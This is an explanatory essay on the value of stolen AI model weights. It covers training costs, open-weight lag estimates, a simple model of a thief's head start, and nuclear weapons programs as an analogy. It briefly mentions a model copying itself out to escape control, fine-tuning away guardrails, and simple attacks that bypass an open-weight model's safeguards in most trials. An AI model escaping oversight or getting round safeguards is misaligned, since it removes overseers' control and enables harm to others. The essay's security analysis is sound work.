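# What stolen AI model weights are worth without the know-how of the lab that made them

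## What a thief of model weights gets and what stays behind

After training, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple calculating units, and together they determine how the model responds to a piece of text. The weights of a leading model take up a few terabytes of storage. Anyone with the weights, compatible software and enough suitable chips can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

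A thief who copies a model's weights leaves behind almost everything else, including the training data, the training code, the data centres and the people who know how to use them. Opinions differ widely on how much the weights are worth without these. The answer affects what companies and governments should guard most closely and how alarmed they should be if it is stolen.

### How developers make and run a model

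Most developers say little about their methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly everything, so its models make a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights.

The team first assembled the training data by gathering web pages, academic papers and other text, removing duplicates and poor material, and deciding how much of each kind to use. The cleaned pool held about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), from which the team drew a mix of about 6 trillion.

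In pretraining, a program feeds the model this text and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the program slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. At the leading companies this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on at most 1,024 chips. That includes two short final phases, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering material and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

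Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. The developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to favour whatever scored well. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can also come from a program that checks the result. For the larger Olmo 3 model this took about nine days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as highly labour-intensive and identifies it, together with extra computing at the time of use, as the main source of recent gains.

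Throughout this process, developers test intermediate versions of the model to decide which to keep, and designing those tests takes skill. Small trial models often score no better than chance on hard tasks, so Ettinger and colleagues built their own collection of tests, with substitute measures that give a usable signal at small scale.

The last stage is serving, or inference, which means loading the weights onto chips and answering requests. Companies add software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests and "scaffolding" that lets the model use tools and carry out plans. The result is a system such as ChatGPT, which contains several models, including GPT-5.

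Each stage leaves a different residue in the weights.

| Stage | What ends up in the weights | What stays outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data work | General patterns and some memorised passages | The datasets, the filters, the proportions of the mix |
| Pretraining | The knowledge and language ability of the base model | Training code, settings, logs, copies of the weights from earlier in the run |
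| Post-training | The habits of an assistant, including its refusals | Example answers, reward models, training tasks and the programs that check them |
| Evaluation | Nothing directly, though test results decide which version survives | Test suites, scores, the staff's reasons for their choices |
| Serving | Nothing | Serving software, scaffolding, filters, chips and the engineers who run them |

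The lab's experiments, including failed ones, also stay behind, and they account for most of the computing. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days from the start of training to the tested 32-billion-weight reasoning model would cost about $2.75 million, but that covers only a small part of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the total computing for the Olmo 3 family at 8.34 million chip-hours, not counting the generation of artificial training data. Only 1.49 million went into the final runs. The other 82.2% went into trial runs, comparisons of data mixes, searches for good settings and runs that failed. That share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 91% for every stage of post-training. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs take only 10–23% of research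 computing at three major AI companies.

A thief benefits somewhat from the discarded 82%, because the settings that won the comparisons shaped the weights. But the thief gets no record of which settings lost or why the staff gave up on them, so a team that wants to train the next model has to rediscover much of that. How much is hard to say, because computing time is a crude measure of what a lab learned and a competent rival would not repeat every mistake.

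### What the file gives away

A weights file stores its numbers in blocks called tensors, each with fixed dimensions. In a forum question, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a user wondered whether thieves of an unreleased model, about which nothing is public, would end up with "an inferior bizarro model". One reply was that they would get at least the list of tensors and their sizes, probably with helpful names, and perhaps more in the accompanying metadata.

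An engineer can work out much of the network's architecture from such a list, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how large its vocabulary is. Some parts of the design have no weights and so don't appear in the list, such as the activation function, which is the formula each unit applies to its input, and, in models that use only some of their parts for each token, the number of parts used at once. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is usually in a separate file. With a conventional design these gaps are probably minor, since a thief can try the usual options and see which produces sensible text. The gaps would be harder to fill with a novel design. A guess that is almost right might produce a model that works but is somewhat worse than the original, and the thief would have nothing to compare it with.

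The thief may not need to guess the model's architecture. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out that an architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and many more employees have to know it.

The file contains nothing about how the lab arrived at those numbers. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post on attackers' motives, Banerjee writes that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". He makes an exception for a company that trained a model on its own internal documents. The weights might then contain its trade secrets, and an attacker could try to extract them by asking the model. A reader objected that current models do not reveal the techniques used to train them, and doubted that the training data include those techniques. The objection seems right for a model trained on public text, but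 it would not be persuasive for one trained on a company's research notes.

### The know-how that does not travel with the file

Work on technology transfer supplies some terms for what the thief lacks. The oldest is tacit knowledge, which means skill and judgment that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins found evidence for the idea in the 1970s, when he followed laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded from published descriptions alone; the successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins later distinguished knowledge that people could explain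 but have not from knowledge that cannot be explained at all.

That separation matters in AI, where much of what is called tacit knowledge may just be unpublished. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025 that "Code and data is hard, but ideas is easy" to take from a company. Firms hire one another's leading staff largely for the ideas they bring. His example was an engineer who had helped Google's Gemini handle inputs of a million tokens and then moved to Meta. People in the industry then expected the next Meta model to do the same. The engineer could have explained part of how to do this in an afternoon. Meta presumably could get the rest, such as a sense of which early results to trust, only by hiring the engineer.

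Codified knowledge, by contrast, is written down in documents, code or designs, so others can copy it without its authors' help. The Olmo 3 release is an unusually complete example because anyone can download its data, training code, test suites, logs and intermediate checkpoints. At a secretive company, the same material exists but is scattered. According to a 2026 RAND report, algorithmic insights, unlike weights, are hard to confine to a few secured servers.

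Complementary assets are the other things needed to profit from a technology. The economist David Teece introduced the term in 1986 to explain why inventors often lose out to imitators who own factories and sales channels. For AI, these assets include chips, data, software infrastructure and teams. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka expected budgets and hardware to set companies apart. He expected no company to hold a technology that others lack, because researchers change employers so often. Lambert agreed that ideas move freely, but gave more importance to human effort and organisational culture, neither of which a thief gets by copying a weights file.

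In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity, depends on what it already knows, and that it learns this largely by doing its own research. Raschka mentions that the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, use the same architecture as those of its rival DeepSeek. Moonshot could use DeepSeek's published design because it had people who knew how to train a large model. The same papers would have been of little use to a firm without such people.

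### Three uses, and a dispute that runs them together

A thief may want to run the model as it is, or to adapt it by training it further, for instance to remove its refusals. The most ambitious aim is to succeed it by building a better model. Open-weight models, which are public and legal to use, show how running or adapting a model differs from rebuilding it. Anyone can modify them arbitrarily and use them without oversight, as Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors wrote in 2026. But the blogger Vivian Voss writes that someone who can run such a model still "cannot reconstruct it."

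Most of the statements people make about stolen weights are plausible for one of these uses and doubtful for another.

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, is the standard case for guarding weights above all else. RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work because they combine all the expensive ingredients. It quotes training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the algorithmic improvements. RAND argues that an attacker who has the weights needs only the architecture and computing power for inference, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. RAND's concern is that a stolen model could be abused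 without restrictions or monitoring. Its case is strong on running and adapting a stolen model, but it does not try to show that a thief could build the next one.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, goes further and calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the expense. This is close to true for someone who wants to use the model, but the Olmo 3 accounts suggest otherwise for someone who wants to improve on it. A developer who has trained a model also has the data, the code and the memory of what failed.

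Some sceptics' doubts about the value of weights alone concern understanding a model and building its successor. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its previous generation of models, describes open weights as only the final product of complex development pipelines, and as insufficient by themselves for many kinds of research. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not do much for the Chinese government, and that protecting the recipes was more urgent.

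In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) doubts the value of merely running a stolen model. He imagines that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while developers spend a hundred times more computing on each answer. The weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says falls about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for the answers, and at the scale on which leading companies operate, they would cost far more than training. Even at RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens, the costs add up if a hard task takes millions of them. But Ord's conclusion depends on developers spending the extra computing on answers. If they spend it during training instead, they pay for it once, and a thief who takes the weights gets the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers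 doing both.

The security engineer Alec Muffett raises a different doubt. When RAND stated that protecting models from theft will become more important, he answered, "Um, no; they will become less important." He compares AI models to Unix source code, cryptography and pirated music, which people also failed to control, and notes that people already run models of 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. His point, too, is about running models. It applies better to models that have an open equivalent than to a secret model well ahead of anything public.

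In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, rejects the view that weights hardly matter if DeepSeek could match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for a few million dollars. He replies that DeepSeek's total costs were much higher and that future models will be far more expensive to match. He concedes that weights are only part of an AI system. He also expects most algorithmic secrets to leak, since a person can pass one on in a sentence or two. He sees this as a reason to concentrate on protecting the weights, because the secrets are valuable only insofar as they help someone make better weights or use them well.

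Banerjee's list is the most useful of these texts because it takes the motives one at a time, although he says he dictated it in seven minutes and polished it for an hour. He thinks selling access to a stolen model would not be profitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI. He also thinks a thief could not learn how to do AI research from the weights, for the reasons already given, but could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but he doubts the price would stay that high if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He adds two cases in which no one is seeking an advantage over the lab: activists who publish the weights on principle, and a model that copies itself out to escape control.

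His remaining motive is that running a stolen model could also help the thief build its successor. Suppose a company is using an unreleased model internally and that model makes its AI research five times faster. A thief could use the copy to speed up its own research, and Banerjee thinks this would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. Without such an effect, he says, the theft may not be worth the trouble. Aschenbrenner makes the same exception to his remark about GPT-4. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do the work of an AI researcher, because China could then automate its own research even from far behind. Elsewhere in the chapter he compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting a duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos, which would have given them bombs but no way to make more. A stolen model that can do AI research, by contrast, could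 help the thief work out the missing know-how. Banerjee's factor of five is an illustration, and a thief would get such a speedup only with enough chips to run both the model and the experiments it proposes.

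## Why a copied model may lose its value, and when it does not

Banerjee and Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, both doubt that a copy of an ordinary model would do a rival much good without the lab's know-how. The full argument for that view has three premises:

1. The frontier moves. Labs keep producing better models, while the stolen file stays as it was on the day of the theft.
2. Improving a model takes know-how and complementary assets that are not in the file.
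3. The thief lacks these things and cannot get them before the copy falls behind.

If all three conditions hold, the thief gets only a brief advantage. But the conditions matter to different degrees for running the model, adapting it and building its successor.

If a thief only wants to run the model, and has the chips and engineers to do it, the copy loses value only as better models appear. That loss is limited, because the copy keeps its abilities as it ages. If it could find flaws in a bank's software in April, it can still find them in December, unless the bank has fixed them. The thief benefits from the theft until it could get an equally good model without stealing, from its own staff or from an open-weight release. The victim's next model does not by itself end that benefit, because if only the victim kept improving its models, the copy would remain the best model the thief could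 get. The victim's pace does matter in a contest between states or companies, where each side cares about being ahead.

The lab's know-how matters for some adaptations of a stolen model and hardly at all for others. Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's reports, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can fine-tune away the guardrails trained into a model. Making the model a better programmer or agent is harder because it requires the training tasks, checking programs and staff that stayed at the lab.

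Only a thief who wants to build the model's successor faces all three obstacles. Even then, the third premise would be true of a criminal gang but largely false of a company that already trains its own large models.

### Weights compared with insights

RAND's second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the value of stolen weights with that of stolen techniques. Weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can use or retrain the model at once, without doing its own research. An algorithmic insight, such as a new training method, a more efficient architecture or a better way to select data, gives a "generative advantage" because the thief can adapt it to its own equipment and use it in successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable,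 in certain respects, than any single model.

A thief can use a stolen training recipe to build new models only if they have enough computing power, data and engineering talent. A thief without these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap. So the value of an insight varies more from thief to thief than the value of weights does.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that relies on a reward model of people's preferences. Someone who had stolen the core techniques before they were published would have had no model to use, but could have made every language model they trained afterward much more usable.

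Insights can lose value too, either because a better technique comes along or because someone else makes the same discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays valuable its shelf life, which is only weeks for some insights and might be years for others. An insight is therefore not always the better thing to steal, because a trick that rivals will find next month is probably worth less than a model half a year ahead of theirs. The report's comparison rests on reasoning, since the researchers did not try to measure the effect of any particular theft.

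In language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. The computing used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year. Together, these raised effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month-old model had about a quarter of the effective compute of a new one, and a three-month-old model had about half.

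### An illustration in months

How long a copy stays useful depends mainly on how far behind the thief was, how soon they can get the copy running and how well they can improve it.

Suppose the thief's best model is G months behind the victim's and would stay G months behind without the theft. In month 0, the thief copies the victim's best model. The thief puts the copy into use d months later and from then on improves it at r times the victim's pace.

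The simplest way to compare the models is to measure each one's level by the month in which the victim reached it. The stolen model is at level 0, and in month t the victim is at level t. The thief's own models are G months behind the victim, at level t − G, so they match the stolen model in month G. A thief who can only run the copy benefits from it for G − d months, from month d to month G. A thief who can also improve the copy has brought it to level r(t − d) by month t, and so lags the victim by t − r(t − d) months.

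Suppose the thief starts six months behind the victim (G = 6) and needs one month to put the copy into use (d = 1). If the thief only runs the copy, its advantage over the thief's own best model shrinks from five months at first use to nothing by month 6. If the thief can also improve the copy at 0.8 times the victim's pace (r = 0.8), the thief's lag drops to one month, then grows by a fifth of a month every month and returns to six months in month 26. If the thief can match the victim's pace (r = 1), the lag stays at one month permanently.

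With G = 3, the same thief gains much less. Running the copy helps for two months, and improving it at r = 0.8 helps until month 11. At r = 1 the lag again stays at one month.

| What the thief can do with the copy (d = 1) | Thief was 6 months behind | Thief was 3 months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run it only | Ahead of old lag until month 6 | Until month 3 |
| Improve it at half the victim's pace | Until month 11 | Until month 5 |
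| Improve it at 0.8 times the victim's pace | Until month 26 | Until month 11 |
| Improve it at the victim's pace | Lag of 1 month for good | Lag of 1 month for good |

Setting the lag equal to G gives the month in which the advantage runs out, (G − rd)/(1 − r). This month is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. With G = 6, raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the end of the advantage from month 26 to month 51, whereas keeping r at 0.8 and eliminating the setup delay moves it only to month 30. So a thief who wants a lasting gain should care more about its ability to improve the model than about how fast it can start running it. For a thief who can only run the copy, the delay matters a great deal. If G is three months and the copy takes three months to set up, the thief gains nothing.

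A follower whose lag stays constant is already moving at the leader's pace, so r = 1 may not be too generous an assumption for a thief. But followers keep up partly by reading what the leaders publish, studying their products and skipping approaches that others have tried without success. A thief near the front would have less of this help and would also be working on an unfamiliar model without its training data or records, so an r somewhat below 1 seems likelier even for a skilled thief. The best evidence on r comes from companies that built on models trained by others, and the best evidence on d comes from engineers who have run such models at scale.

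The formula also assumes that the thief can keep improving the same copy indefinitely, but labs replace their models with newly trained ones from time to time. When the thief has to train a new model too, the old weights help much less and r may fall. "For good" in the table means for as long as the thief can keep up the pace, including through such a replacement.

### How far behind followers are now

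A thief who only wants to run a model can download an open-weight one, so G is at most how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. G is smaller if the thief is a lab whose private models are better than the open-weight ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown by a day every day since. The real G thus rises between releases and falls with each good one. A thief therefore gains most from a theft shortly before its own next model is due, when its lag is greatest, unless that next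 model is already almost as good as the stolen one.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. The research organisation Epoch AI found that it has averaged four months since January 2026 on its general capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. By that measure, closed models manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones.

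The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scores about the same as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for a leading closed model from March, 162 for one from April and 171 for the best in October. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute separately measured a gap of four to seven months, using slightly older models, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

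The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them. Mantell and Stewart also report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks from Epoch AI's own work. A thief who wants useful work rather than a good score may therefore be further behind than the three months on Raschka's index. If the lag were ten months, running a copy would help for nine months.

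The assumption of a constant lag is only roughly right. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed models' lead at about six months and says it has held for several years. Raschka's figures for the day of release vary more than that suggests, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. On the general index, by contrast, the estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. These changes show no clear trend, so a constant G is a reasonable simplification over a year or so.

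### Models that nobody has released

These estimates date a model from its release or announcement, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who gets into a lab could take one of those private models.

If the stolen model is u months ahead of anything the victim has released, the thief's own models need G + u months to catch up with it, and running the copy helps for G + u − d months. With G = 3 and d = 1, a copy of a model three months from release (u = 3) helps for five months, compared with two for the victim's best released model. The gain is smaller if the thief also has unreleased models that are better than its public ones.

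Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It scores 165 on the index that Mantell and Stewart report, and no open-weight model had matched that score by late October. Someone who had copied the model in April would have had about six months in which it beat every open-weight model, at least on this index.

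*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by security researchers at Anthropic, is less reassuring about the gap. It treats GLM-5.3 as having abilities similarly strong to those of Mythos Preview, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. The gap could be five months or more than six, depending on how similar the two models have to be.

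### When a few months are enough

The illustration measures the thief's position relative to competitors, but some thieves are not trying to compete. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models limits the value of stolen weights. Nevo said it depends on the use. He thought this concern was relevant to competition between countries, though a theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage". He worried most about someone using a model to do something terrible, in which case it makes no difference that the company has a better model a few months later.

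His remark about years is hard to reconcile with present lags if the thief only runs the model, since open-weight models would catch up in well under a year. The remark is more plausible if the thief can improve the copy at close to the victim's pace. His point about misuse does not depend on the lag in the same way, because an attacker who uses the model to break into a network keeps the documents or the money after the model is out of date.

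Cybersecurity gives a rough idea of what such a head start is worth. In the months before GLM-5.3 arrived, the defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. An attacker with a stolen copy could have looked for the same flaws in those months and exploited some of them before anyone installed a fix.

Some attacks need far less time. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks have to happen after a fix is published and before users receive the update, so a model that stays ahead for two months has enough time to carry them out.

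GLM-5.3 also limits what a thief can gain by stealing a similarly capable model. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is Anthropic's, and it favours the company's own models over those of a competitor, Zhipu AI. Still, if an attacker can download a capable model and easily bypass its safeguards, stealing an equally capable one is hardly worth the risk. For misuse, a stolen model is most valuable after a lab first builds a dangerous ability and before an open-weight model has it too. A single attack may need only a few days of that period.

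### Thieves who come back, and victims who respond

A thief who can steal every new model does not need to improve any of them. If d = 1 and they steal a model every four months, they are never more than five months behind, even if they only run the copies. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* relies on a similar idea when it argues that the winner of a race to very advanced AI would not keep its lead for long if the loser could easily steal the weights. After a single theft, the loser would have to improve the copy at the winner's pace to stay close.

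Banerjee expects labs to tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might get only "one chance", though he would not be surprised if there were many. He also expects a company to respond if a thief starts selling access to its unreleased model. The company could release its own best model and undercut the thief, and it could prove the theft if it had trained the model to react to a secret passphrase. To avoid this, a thief would have to keep the copy private, which rules out most commercial uses but not espionage, weapons research or work on the thief's own next model.

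## What weapons programs show about copying without the original team

Several governments have tried to copy a secret technology from documents, drawings or purchased equipment, without the people who developed it. Historians know most about the nuclear weapons programs. Some of these began with a stolen or donated design, one began with staff who had worked on the original, and others had neither. Comparisons between them are rough because the countries also differed in money, industry and urgency, but they help estimate how much know-how a design leaves out, and therefore how fast a thief could improve a stolen model.

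### Why later programs took longer than the first

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that skill embodied in people was crucial to making the bomb, and that programs without those people had to partly reinvent the bomb. The argument draws on interviews with weapons designers and on the histories of the first American bombs and of later programs in other countries. It also appears in full as a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996).

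The physicists who planned Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, expected a small job. By 1943 they understood the basic physics well. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that once there was enough nuclear material, building a bomb would be "easy and obvious". The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Gaps in the physics caused some of this growth, but many of the hardest problems were in engineering and manufacture, and the theory had not revealed them.

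MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had powerful computer models, but they described these as approximations and relied on experienced colleagues to judge when to trust them. One designer tried to write this judgment down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right scientific background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

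The designers had a motive for talking this way, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the claim that their skill depended on live tests helped their cause. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend written knowledge.

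The national histories don't depend on anyone's testimony about their own importance. The table follows MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

| Program | What it had from an earlier program | Years from start to first atomic test | Further years to first hydrogen bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Nothing | 3 (1942–45) | 7 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed documents from a spy | 4 (1945–49) | 4 |
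| Britain | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 (1947–52) | 5 |
| France | No known design; a few scientists with wartime experience of producing nuclear material | 5 (1955–60) | 8 |
| China | Soviet training and industrial help, but no full design | About 9 (1955–64) | 3 |

Every country that followed the United States took longer to build a bomb, although each knew from the start that it was possible. These durations are weaker evidence about know-how than they seem, because each country had to build an industry to produce uranium or plutonium as well as design a weapon, and nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. For this reason MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to draw conclusions like "it takes so many years to design a bomb".

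The last column, however, shows that three of the four followers moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters more for the first step into a technology than for later ones. Doubts about whether early hydrogen bomb designs could work had also held the Americans back, and the followers had no such doubts.

### Two copies of the same bomb

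The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the bomb that the United States tested in New Mexico in July 1945, and both got much of what they knew from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked on central parts of the design with the British team at Los Alamos. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb, and after the war he worked on the British one.

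In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's papers. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. The copy took four years. Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, and although an official questioned why he needed so many, he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. The scientists had little experience of industrial production, so the project brought in senior engineers to take charge of it. Those involved considered the finished device very close to the American one, with minor differences.

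Others thought espionage had saved more time than Khariton's remark suggests. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put the gain at 18 months or more. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb without intelligence, a gain of two or three years. The Soviet project took four years, so these estimates imply that espionage shortened it by roughly a quarter to two-fifths. They are guesses about what would have happened without espionage, and they cover all Soviet atomic spying, not only Fuchs's papers.

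Khariton's remark and these estimates are compatible. His team still had to do the experiments, but the papers showed which approaches had worked. The Americans had pursued several routes at once because they did not know which would succeed. With Fuchs's information and the official American history of the project, published in 1945, the Soviet leaders could concentrate on one fissile material and one design. They still had to build the industry to produce that material. If the supply of material set the pace, as it may have for much of the period, even perfect blueprints would have brought the date forward only a little.

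The British had people as well as information. More than twenty members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, in many of its divisions. When the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they had to leave the written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. They hoped the manual would let Britain duplicate the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work".

The veterans had only part of the know-how the program needed. They could list the components and explain the principles, but none of them had worked on every part of the project, and they often knew what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. They had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were in American files. In 1944, planners had imagined a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, the program employed more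 than 5,000 people in non-industrial posts, over 1,000 of them on the weapon itself.

Missing know-how does not account for all of the five years. Britain had less money than the United States, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The British also chose to change the original design because they considered the American way of preparing the bomb for a flight unsafe. That change led to others, each of which needed new calculations and trials. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the team solved some serious problems only at the last moment before the 1952 test.

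Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, and the British government did not do the same for its own. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of experienced staff from the effect of resources, so Britain's slower progress does not show that Fuchs's papers were more useful than twenty colleagues with first-hand experience.

### A laboratory with all the documents

In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with Los Alamos. Livermore staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down, and the government supplied the fissile material, but most of the staff lacked practice. The laboratory's core group was about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, half of them young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Poor relations with Los Alamos made it hard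 to learn from colleagues there in person.

Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in March and April 1953, failed. After the first, the tower that had held the device was still standing. A third test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

In *The Less Apparent Component* (Dennis), a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Michael Dennis takes the episode as evidence that even well-trained people in the same country, with access to the same secrets, had trouble making a weapon without experience. But the two failed devices were not copies, because Livermore had deliberately chosen designs unlike those of Los Alamos. Dennis mentions this, as do MacKenzie and Spinardi. The failures therefore show how hard it was for newcomers to improve on a design they could read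 about in full, but not that Livermore would have been unable to copy it.

The overseas programs support the same conclusion. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, each program's first test succeeded. They admit that this counts against a strong version of their thesis, since teams without essential skills should have failed more often. The Soviet and British teams stayed close to a bomb they knew had worked, and their copies worked too, though they took years to make. Judgment seems to have mattered most when a team departed from a proven design.

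### Designs and equipment from abroad

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had tested in 1966. Dennis, relying on news reports, dates the transfer to 1982 and says Pakistan also received enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's program. According to a report that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, the Pakistanis needed several years to master one central part of the weapon, even with a proven design. One American official compared the design to a cookbook and said that having one does not mean "you can make a cake on the first try".

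Pakistan also obtained plans by theft in the 1970s, when the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the European consortium Urenco. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses this case to argue that stolen technology can slow a program down. Urenco had already abandoned the design when Khan took it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine in favour of the stolen one and had to revise its other plans to suit it. Montgomery cites an estimate by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges by themselves needed an average of two.

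Part of that difference comes from Pakistan's choice of a harder machine, so missing know-how does not directly explain all four extra years. But the theft led Pakistan to make that choice, because having an advanced design made it attractive to people who had not learned enough to see that a simpler one would suit them better.

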